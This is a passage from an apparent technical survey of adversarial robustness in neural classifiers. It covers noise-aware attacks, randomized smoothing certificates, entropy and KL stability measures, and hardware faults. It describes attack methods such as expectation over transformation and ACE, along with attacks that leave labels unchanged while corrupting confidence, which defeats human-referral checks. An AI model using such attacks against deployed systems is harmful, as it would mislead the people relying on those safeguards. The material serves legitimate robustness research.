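Adversarial perturbations and random noise affect the toy network differently. The network outputs B only when s = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is between 0.7 and 0.967, and s is 0.5 at the grey input. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 per pixel gives s a standard deviation of 0.173. An attack with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 0.2 can move s by up to 0.346.

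| Disturbance | Label changes to B |
|---|---|
| Noise alone | 12% |
| Smallest δ that works without noise, then noise | 44% |
| Best δ chosen before the noise | 56% |
| Best δ chosen after seeing the noise | 80% |
| Best δ without noise | 100% |

The smallest successful δ moves s only to the edge of B's region, and noise pushes it back out about half the time. Aiming for the middle of the region, at 0.833, works better. An attacker who sees the noise can correct for it and fails only when the noise has pushed s too far down to reach B's region.

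### Attacks that allow for noise

To plan for noise in a real network, an attacker looks for the δ that maximises the average loss over η. PGD needs only one change. At each step, the attacker

1. draws a batch of noise patterns and adds each to the current image x + δ,
2. computes the gradient of the loss for every noisy copy and averages the gradients,
3. moves δ along the average and pulls it back inside the allowed size.

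This method, often called expectation over transformation, matters when testing defences that rely on noise, because an attack that ignores the noise can make such a defence look better than it is. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes several of these defences, including one that adds Gaussian noise to the input and the hidden layers in both training and use. In the toy network, an attack that ignores the noise succeeds 44% of the time, while one that accounts for it succeeds 56%.

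### Randomized smoothing

If noise can weaken an attack, a defender can add it deliberately. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f, called the base classifier, runs it on many noisy copies of the input, and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a perturbation this vote can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up B. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the vote cannot change as long as

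‖δ‖₂ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The proof considers every classifier with these probabilities and finds the one that the attacker would like most.

1. The attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. It makes points that lie in the direction of δ more likely and points on the opposite side less likely.
2. A loses the most votes if f assigns A to exactly the points that become least likely. These points lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
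3. For A to have probability p_A before the attack, that boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to it, so A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. By the same argument, B's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A stays ahead while Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16. The noise is far larger, with a norm of about 194 on a 224-by-224 colour image. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it "drowns out" the small adversarial perturbation.

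The proof does not depend on the design of f, so the network can be any size. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because for any longer δ, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its vote.

Step 3 also explains the linear example, where p_A was Φ(4). With σ = 0.25, an attack of norm 0.5 reduces this to Φ(4 − 2), or 97.7%, so the label changes 2.3% of the time. No classifier with the same failure rate under noise alone can have a higher failure rate under this attack and noise combined. A noise test therefore limits the damage from a combined perturbation if the attacker chooses first and the noise is Gaussian. If none of 10,000 noise draws changes the label, the failure rate under noise is at most about 0.03% at 95% confidence. An attack of norm 0.5 can then raise it to at most 7.6%.

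The certificate covers the vote, not the base classifier. At the toy network's grey input, with σ = 0.1, p_A is 0.88 and the certified radius is 0.117. The base network changes its label at a distance of 0.115, just inside that radius, while the vote does not change until 0.140. The certificate also holds only if the noise is unpredictable to the attacker, who must fix δ before the noise is drawn.

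### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Run the network on about 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label.
2. Run it on 10,000 to 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. Take 1 minus this limit as the upper limit for p_B, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower limit for p_A is below 0.5, abstain.

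*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses this procedure for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies. If 9,900 of them receive label A, the lower limit for p_A is about 0.9865, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.11, compared with 1.16 if p_A were 0.99.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius can be no more than 3.20σ. With 100,000 copies the limit is 3.81σ, so ten times the computation increases the radius by at most 19%.

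With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take over 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) gives the same figure and proposes instead training a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then correcting its predictions with a calibration step.

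Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a linear approximation of the network around the image. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. They say the formal guarantee still holds, but their confidence limit accounts only for sampling error, so the certified radius can be too large if the linear approximation overestimates p_A.

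Predicting a label without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can cause abstentions by making the vote closer. In the linear example, an attack of norm 0.99 is inside the certified radius of 1 but leaves label A with only 51.6% of the vote, so a defender using 100 copies would almost always abstain.

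### Certified accuracy in 2025

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the vote is correct and has a certified radius of at least r. An ordinary network has low certified accuracy because it was not trained on such noisy images, so p_A is low. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. A newer approach removes most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, and then classifies the result. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier.

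A denoiser's mistakes can mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained their classifier on the worst of these mistakes. They drew random noise, adjusted it along the gradient to raise the loss, denoised the noisy image and trained on the result. In effect, they trained against an attacker who sees the noise before choosing a perturbation. The table compares their certified accuracies on ImageNet with those of a classifier trained on images denoised after adding ordinary random noise, and with the 2019 results.

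| ℓ₂ radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Random noise, denoised | Adjusted noise, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | not given | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | not given | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues evaluated certified accuracy on only 100 ImageNet images, so each ImageNet percentage has a standard error of up to five points. Their CIFAR-10 results, which use 500 images, are more precise. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the noise raised certified accuracy from 57.0% to 62.8% at radius 0.5 and from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1, but made no difference at radius 0.25.

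SmoothAdv, an older method without a denoiser, trains on adversarial perturbations that target the vote, using the kind of averaged attack described above. It does better at small radii, with 74.9% compared with 69.6% at radius 0.25, but reaches only 39.6% at radius 1.

On MNIST, Hedayatnia and colleagues used smoothing to certify 92.0% of images at a radius of 1.25. The best local Lipschitz bounds in Xu and Sivaranjani's experiment certified a mean radius of 0.0122, about a hundredth of that. The networks were different, and smoothing certifies a vote with 99.9% confidence rather than the network itself with certainty. But the gap explains why smoothing became the usual way to certify large networks.

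### The limits of smoothing

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it lowers p_A by hiding more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that no single σ works well for both small and large radii. The ImageNet table above does not show this problem because its rows come from more than one classifier. The version with adjusted noise has a clean accuracy of 79% in the rows up to radius 1.5, but 68% from 2.0 upwards.

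Choosing σ separately for each image would help, but an attacker might then change σ by changing the image. The proof would no longer apply, because it compares two noise distributions with the same σ. Sun and colleagues show that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use a second smoothed network that chooses σ by vote and has its own certified radius. The whole system is certified up to the smaller of the two radii.

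This increases computation by about 60%. Compared with earlier methods that vary σ, it increased certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and by 20.0% at radius 0.75. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to 60%.

The certificate is also much weaker for perturbations that change every pixel. An ℓ₂ radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.16/√d, which is about 5 of the 255 steps of brightness for a CIFAR-10 image but less than one step for a 224-by-224 image. A classifier can tolerate more noise in larger images. Shrinking a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts the noise to a quarter, so the classifier can cope with about four times the σ. But any visible pattern also has four times the ℓ₂ norm at the larger size, so the larger radius covers roughly the same visible change.

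### Criteria between the average and the worst case

Smoothing treats δ as worst-case and η as random. The semi-random regime combines the two by limiting the attacker to a random subspace. A third approach uses a single random perturbation and chooses how much weight to give the rare values that do the most damage.

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues proposed such a scale in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. For a loss ℓ(δ) and perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, they calculate

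(the average of ℓ(δ)^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, large losses dominate and the result approaches the maximum loss. Suppose the loss is 5 for 1% of perturbations and 0.1 for the rest. The result is 0.15 for q = 1, 3.2 for q = 10, and 4.8 for q = 100.

For large q, random sampling gives estimates that are too low, because it rarely finds the perturbations with a high loss. Rice and colleagues instead start with ordinary random perturbations and gradually favour those with a higher loss, using the gradient to find them. The geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates the value for q. They measured three CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel:

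| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained with random noise is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one is best from q = 100. Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under PGD. One reason is that the most damaging perturbations occupy a tiny share of the space. If that share is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, a region with a loss of 18 contributes only about 5.7 at q = 1,000. This makes q hard to interpret, since no value corresponds to an acceptable failure rate.

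Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a tolerance ρ that is easier to interpret. An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ of random perturbations cause an error. This is probabilistic stability with confidence υ = 1 − ρ, except that the label must also be correct. To train for it, they draw random perturbations of each image and lower the average loss over the fraction ρ with the highest loss.

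The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Clean | Random noise, average | At least 99% of noise patterns | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The ordinary network has higher average accuracy under noise than the adversarially trained one, but it does worse when the test requires correct labels on 99% of noise patterns. Probabilistic training scores best on both measures and keeps almost all the accuracy on clean inputs, but it gives no protection against PGD attacks.

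Robey and colleagues also prove that, for two Gaussian classes and the best linear classifier, the loss in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above zero but does not shrink for ρ = 0. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this result as an advantage over adversarial training. But the requirement also becomes easier to meet as d grows. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, tolerating 99% of perturbations from a ball of radius ε requires the same margin as tolerating every perturbation of norm 0.042ε. The loss in accuracy is therefore small largely because the classifier has to resist a much smaller attack.

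### Mixtures of perturbation types

An attacker can also combine two adversarial perturbations without any random noise, for example by rotating an image slightly and then changing its pixels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether a network that resists each type separately also resists a mixture of them.

For a fair comparison, a mixed attack gets no more total allowance than a single attack. An attacker who uses a share β of the allowance for the first type of perturbation may use at most a share 1 − β of the allowance for the second. For a linear classifier and two norm limits, such as ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ (the sum of the absolute changes), mixing does not help the attacker. If the first attack at full strength lowers the margin by 0.9 and the second by 0.7, a half-and-half mixture lowers it by 0.8, which is less than the first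 attack alone.

Rotation does not follow this rule, because half a rotation can lower the margin by more than half as much as the full rotation does. Suppose the margin is 1 and a full rotation or a full ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 0.9, so neither changes the label alone. If half the rotation lowers the margin by 0.7 and half the ℓ∞ attack lowers it by another 0.45, the total is 1.15 and the label changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a simple data distribution, mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts gives a strictly stronger attack even on a linear classifier.

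They then tested networks that they had trained on the more damaging of two attacks for each image. For the mixture with rotation, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, ran an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining allowance on each transformed image, and kept the worst result. Accuracy on 1,000 test images was:

| Data | Perturbation types | Attacker chooses one type | Attacker can mix them |
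|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ℓ₁ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ perturbations makes little difference, as it would for a linear classifier, but mixing ℓ∞ with rotation lowers accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 points on MNIST. The attacker in this experiment can try many random rotations and sees each one before choosing the pixel changes. Accuracy would be higher if the image were rotated only once at random, for example by a badly mounted camera.

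Training against one type of perturbation alone can leave a network almost defenceless against another. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy under them, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ attack and a rotation. For some data, no training can avoid this conflict. Tramèr and Boneh construct a task in which one input value is a strong clue and the other values are weak clues. A small ℓ∞ change reverses all the weak clues, and an ℓ₁ change concentrated on one value reverses the strong clue. They prove that no classifier can achieve better than chance accuracy averaged over the two attacks.

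Resistance to one kind of random noise does not fully transfer to another. *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu, 2023) compared Gaussian noise with impulsive noise, which is usually small but occasionally very large, in networks trained on images, heart recordings and hand movements. Training with Gaussian noise helped against impulsive noise, but less than training with impulsive noise did. Networks trained on several kinds of noise at once kept relatively high accuracy across all the kinds tested. The paper did not test these networks against adversarial attacks, so its results cover mixtures of random noise but not noise combined with an adversarial perturbation.

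## Entropy and divergence as measures of stability

Softmax gives every class a probability, and the network's label is the class with the highest one. Researchers summarise these probabilities with two quantities from information theory, entropy and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, to judge stability. However, an accurate network and a useless one can have the same entropy or the same KL divergence.

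### Shannon entropy

The Shannon entropy of the predicted probabilities p₁, …, pₘ is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ).

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln m, when all m classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.30 nats.

Entropy is calculated without reference to the true class, so a low value does not mean that a prediction is correct. With two classes, a wrong prediction at 99% confidence has an entropy of 0.056 nats, while a correct one at 60% has 0.673. A system that accepts only low-entropy predictions would accept the wrong one and reject the correct one. Entropy can also stay the same when the predicted label changes. If noise changes the class probabilities from (90%, 10%) to (10%, 90%), the entropy is 0.325 nats both before and after.

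Like the Lipschitz constant, entropy depends on the scale of the scores. At the toy network's grey input, the entropy is 0.688 nats, and multiplying both scores by 10 lowers it to 0.365 without changing any label. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule that scaling up the scores lowers the entropy without changing any label. Their proof is for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes.

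### KL divergence

The KL divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₘ ln(pₘ/qₘ).

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Its meaning depends on which distributions a researcher compares:

- The true label and the prediction, for each input. The true label puts all its probability on one class y, so the formula reduces to −ln p_y, the usual training loss.
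- The overall frequencies of the true labels and of the predicted labels, over a whole test set.
- The prediction for a clean input and the prediction for the same input with a perturbation.

Only the last of these compares outputs before and after a disturbance. The following table shows how the others behave for three networks that make every prediction at 99% confidence, on a test set with two equally common classes:

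| Behaviour | Accuracy | Entropy | Mean KL from the true label | KL between label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Swaps the two classes | 0% | 0.056 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Always answers A | 50% | 0.056 | 2.31 | infinite |

A network that swaps the two classes gets every input wrong, but it predicts each class as often as that class occurs, so the KL divergence between the predicted and true label frequencies is zero. None of the columns measures stability. The network that always answers A is perfectly stable, and the other two may or may not be.

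### Three networks under noise

Eslami and Song (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks and Noise Perturbations*, applied entropy and KL divergence to three convolutional networks with 7, 10 and 13 layers. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, each with 1,300 training images and 50 test images. To get a clearer view of the networks' uncertainty, they left out common aids to robustness such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They added Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper noise to the training images, the test images or both. Separately, they attacked the 13-layer network with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method. Its accuracy was:

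| Disturbance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.05% | 87.50% | 79.89% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.43% | 79.98% | 74.13% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 80.18% | 76.00% | 76.79% |
| Uniform noise | 80.65% | 75.90% | 77.12% |
| FGSM | 83.19% | 76.90% | 78.91% |
| PGD | 82.32% | 78.60% | 77.01% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 81.21% | 77.10% | 79.80% |

On MNIST, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise seem to do more damage than any of the attacks, but the rows are not directly comparable because Eslami and Song don't give the size of the attacks or the level of the noise in these tests. The noise level matters a great deal. In another of their experiments on CIFAR-10, 1% salt-and-pepper noise lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean images to 54.01%, compared with 76.00% in the table.

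The attacks were probably very weak. Under PGD, the network still had 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, whereas the ordinary network that Robey and colleagues tested had 1.3% accuracy. On the ImageNet classes, Carlini and Wagner's method lowered accuracy by 0.09 points, equivalent to less than one of the 500 test images.

The experiment with stated noise levels is more informative. When the training images also had 1% salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 54.01% to 86.08%, and accuracy on clean ones hardly changed. Training with 1% uniform noise left accuracy on noisy images at about 70% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.50% to 69.42%.

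Eslami and Song then increased the noise in steps up to 30%. Average entropy showed no clear trend in any of the three networks. KL divergence rose with noise in all of them and was lowest for the 13-layer network, which they call the most robust.

Unchanged average entropy does not show that the outputs were stable, because entropy is highest at the decision boundary and falls on both sides of it. With two classes, entropy is 0.040 nats when the correct class's logit is 5 above the other's, 0.692 when it is 0.1 above, and 0.040 again when it is 5 below. Noise that moves some images towards the boundary and others well past it can leave the average unchanged while many predicted labels change.

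The KL result is hard to interpret because Eslami and Song describe it only as KL "between the true label distribution and predicted label distributions", which could refer to the distributions for each input or to overall label frequencies.

If the measure was calculated for each input, the 13-layer network had the lowest loss on noisy images, but that loss includes errors the network would make without noise. The plots start at 3% noise, so they don't show the loss without noise, which would have to be subtracted. If the measure was calculated from label frequencies, a low value means only that the network predicted each class about as often as it occurred, which can happen even when every image is misclassified.

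A rise with noise would also be unsurprising in that case. *APEX* (2026) measured how much the outputs of CIFAR-100 networks differ between images, and found that these differences shrink towards zero as noise increases. At high noise levels, a network therefore gives nearly the same probabilities for every image. Unless those probabilities match the true label frequencies, the two distributions will diverge.

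The results therefore support, at most, a ranking of these three networks under random noise. Eslami and Song also conclude that the 13-layer network is more resilient to adversarial attacks, but they report attacks on that network alone, and their entropy and KL plots vary only the noise. They did not test attacks and noise together on the same image. The study has only one training run for each depth, so the differences between the networks could also come from chance in training.

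### Comparing clean and perturbed predictions

The KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions avoids these problems because it is zero whenever the perturbation has no effect on the output. In the earlier example of networks P and Q, noise lowers P's probability for class A from 98% to 73% and Q's from 57% to 48%. The KL divergence is 0.241 nats for P and 0.020 for Q. By this measure Q is twelve times as stable as P, even though only Q's predicted label changes.

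KL can still give a guarantee about the label. Pinsker's inequality states that if two distributions have a divergence of KL, the probability of any class or set of classes differs between them by at most √(KL/2). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to relate changes in a language model's output distribution to the chance of harmful text. The same inequality applies to a classifier:

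1. Suppose class A has probability p_A on the clean input and the runner-up B has p_B.
2. For B to overtake A, A's loss and B's gain must add up to at least p_A − p_B.
3. Each of these changes is at most √(KL/2), so together they are at most 2√(KL/2).
4. The label therefore cannot change while KL < (p_A − p_B)²/2.

For P, this limit is 0.465 nats, so a KL of 0.241 guarantees that the label stays the same. For Q, the limit is 0.011 nats, so its KL of 0.020 is too large to guarantee this.

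The inequality limits only absolute changes in probability. As *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out, a rare output can become many times more likely while KL stays small. If a perturbation raises the probability of a dangerous output from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL is only about 0.001 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For P, it is 0.241 nats from clean to perturbed and 0.512 nats in reverse. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) recommends starting from the clean prediction when one input is clearly the undistorted reference. It also defines a symmetric version that averages the two directions.

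KL also gives less weight to changes in confident predictions. *FragileFlow* (2026) uses an approximation for small score changes, which for two classes becomes

KL ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · Δ²,

where p is the clean probability of one class and Δ is the change in the score difference. At 98% confidence, the factor p(1 − p) is about 14 times smaller than at 57%, so the same small movement of the scores produces a KL about 14 times smaller. For larger movements, scaling up the scores can have the opposite effect. The FGSM perturbation that changes the toy network's label gives a KL of 0.011 nats. With both scores multiplied by 10, the same perturbation gives 0.83, although the labels are the same as before.

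Engineers can train networks to keep this KL divergence low. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) searches around each training input for the perturbation that increases the divergence most, then trains the network to reduce it. This search does not need the true label, unlike the one in ordinary adversarial training. Stability training instead reduces the KL divergence caused by random distortions and calculates the ordinary loss on clean images only.

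### Transmitted information

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, measure how much the predicted label T reveals about the true label Y:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

H(Y) is the entropy of the true labels, and H(Y|T) is the average entropy that remains once the prediction is known. Both are in bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. In the two-class table above, the network that is always correct transmits one bit per input, and the network that always answers A transmits none. The network that swaps the classes also transmits one bit, because anyone who knows about the swap can recover every true label.

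Galloway and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without, and tested them on 1,000 photographs of house numbers. A network can transmit at most about 3.2 bits on this task. On clean images, the network with weight decay transmitted 2.50 bits at 90% accuracy, and the other transmitted 2.75 bits at 94%.

They then increased the strength of several perturbations. Under Gaussian noise, information fell to zero along with accuracy. Under an attack that turned every 0 into a 1, every 1 into a 2, and so on, information first fell, then rose to its maximum while accuracy was zero. For a set of attacks aimed at every wrong label in turn, information fell to zero and then recovered to about 0.2 bits, because a prediction that is never right still rules out one label.

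Galloway and colleagues argue that the strongest perturbations had turned each image into a real example of the target digit, so the network's answer was no longer really an error. That is plausible for large, visible changes. But I(T;Y) depends only on the true and predicted labels, so an invisible perturbation that shifted every predicted digit by one would also maximize it. A high I(T;Y) under attack is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is also high or people agree that the digits have changed.

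The researchers consider a gradual loss of information a better sign of robustness than a sudden one. Under the attack that shifted every digit by one, the network with weight decay lost about 0.50 bits at the lowest point, and the network without it lost 0.75. They also started from pure noise and adjusted it until each network recognised a digit with full confidence. The digits were clearly visible in the images made for the network with weight decay, but only some were faintly visible in the images made for the other network. This supports their interpretation, although it comes from one pair of networks and one data set.

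### Attacks that change confidence but not the label

Many systems use a network's confidence to decide whether to accept a prediction or refer it to a person. An attacker can make this check useless without changing any labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced such an attack, called ACE. For each image, the attacker

1. computes the gradient of the network's confidence with respect to the pixels,
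2. takes an FGSM-like step that lowers confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong,
3. halves the step and tries again if the label changes.

The attack's damage was measured as the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, an attack with ε = 0.005 raised this average from 7.0% to 43.7% but left accuracy unchanged at 76.01%. When the attacker could compute an EfficientNet's gradients, almost all of the model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

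ACE can work with smaller perturbations than ordinary attacks because it doesn't need to reach the decision boundary. Even with ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step, the ResNet50's average error rate doubled to 14.2%. But an attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file could not make such a small change.

Other ways of estimating confidence also failed. For an ensemble of five ResNet50s, the average error rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 27.9% with ε = 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked the entropy of predictions averaged over several runs with random neurons switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). For one network, the average error rate rose from 9.5% to 21.3%. ACE's main limitation is that the attacker must know, or be able to guess, which predictions are correct.

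Requiring an attack to keep the predicted label unchanged seems to partly determine whether raising or lowering confidence is easier. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. The attacks change the links between nodes. Those meant to raise confidence pushed it almost to 100%, but those meant to lower it often failed for predictions with around 55% confidence, because the second most likely class overtook the predicted one and changed the label.

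Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, did not require the label to stay the same and found that raising entropy was easier than lowering it. They attacked a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. With perturbations limited to an ℓ₂ norm of 0.5, they could easily make the network uncertain about MNIST digits. They had more difficulty making it confident about pictures of letters, which it had not seen in training. Because they used different images for the two tasks, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label constraint.

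*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to models that answer questions about images. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and had to leave the entire written answer identical. On clean images, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 72% to 83% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, this share fell to 9% or less. An attacker without that knowledge could still push it below the chance level of 50% for the two confidence measures tested.

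They also tested whether limiting KL prevents the attack, by keeping the KL between the clean and perturbed output distributions below 0.2 nats for each word or word fragment in the answer. On average, 62% of the attack's effect on a confidence measure calculated from the model's internal activations remained. This limit is not very strict, since by Pinsker's inequality it allows a probability to change by up to 32 percentage points. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% of the effect remained.

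Of the four models, Gemma-3-12B was the clearest case. Under the 0.2-nat limit, its text was statistically indistinguishable from what it generated for clean images, yet 83% to 93% of the effect remained. A perturbation can therefore change a model's internal activations considerably while hardly affecting its output. The attack requires access to the model's gradients, and a perturbation made for one model does not work on another.

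### Entropy when the label is wrong

Entropy usually does not rise when an attack changes the predicted label, so it is not a reliable warning. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared entropy with error rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Low-entropy predictions were seldom wrong on clean images but often wrong under PGD. Among several attack methods, those that raised the loss more also tended to produce lower entropy.

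Lu and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP. On most of 16 data sets, perturbations of only 1/255 per pixel lowered both its accuracy and its average entropy. This would be expected if attacks push images far past the decision boundary. An attack that stops just after crossing it, such as DeepFool, tends to leave entropy higher.

There are exceptions. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports higher uncertainty on images that a network misclassified after FGSM and PGD attacks, but it shows only a few examples. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that a network trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of correct labels, had higher entropy under attack than ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Its gradients were smaller and changed direction more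 often, which slowed PGD's progress. The entropy may therefore have been higher because the attack did not push inputs as far past the decision boundary, and a stronger attack could lower it.

Adversarial training does not reliably solve the problem. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt compared six adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks. They calculated the share of images that a network both accepts and misclassifies, averaged over all entropy thresholds. With standard adversarial training, this share was 7.85% and accuracy averaged 68.05% over clean and attacked images. A newer method, IKL-AT, raised accuracy to 69.90%, but the share also rose slightly, to 8.00%. IKL-AT made fewer errors but more of them were accepted on average, so it must have been worse at giving its errors high entropy.

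For three of the stronger methods, Sournac and colleagues also calculated that a network could accept between 18% and 26% of attacked images if no more than 5% of the accepted predictions were to be wrong. They then trained networks to keep both the probabilities and the overall strength of the evidence for them stable under attack. This raised average accuracy to 71.84% and lowered the share of accepted errors to 6.52%.

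## Hardware faults as perturbations inside the network

A hardware fault changes a number inside the machine instead of the input. Researchers can still measure the resulting change in the scores, the label or the accuracy, but the size of the disturbance depends on how the machine stores numbers.

### Where faults come from

A transient fault occurs once and does no lasting damage to the hardware. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, name high-energy particles as a cause. A particle can flip a bit in memory or in a value the chip is computing. A flip in a computed value affects one run of the network, while a flip in a stored weight affects every run until the machine reloads the weight.

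A permanent fault comes from a physical defect and recurs whenever the machine uses the defective part. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute such defects to wear and process variation, the small differences between transistors from manufacturing. Circuit designers often model a defect as a stuck-at fault, which holds one wire, rather than a whole weight or output, at 0 or 1. A neuron whose whole output is stuck at zero has crashed and contributes nothing to later layers.

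Engineers sometimes accept faults to save energy. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, studied chips whose memory runs at a voltage too low to prevent errors. The share of wrong bits rises exponentially as the voltage falls. Process variation determines which memory cells fail first, so the pattern differs from chip to chip, but a cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at lower ones too. If a network can tolerate errors in 1% of its bits, the memory can use about 30% less energy.

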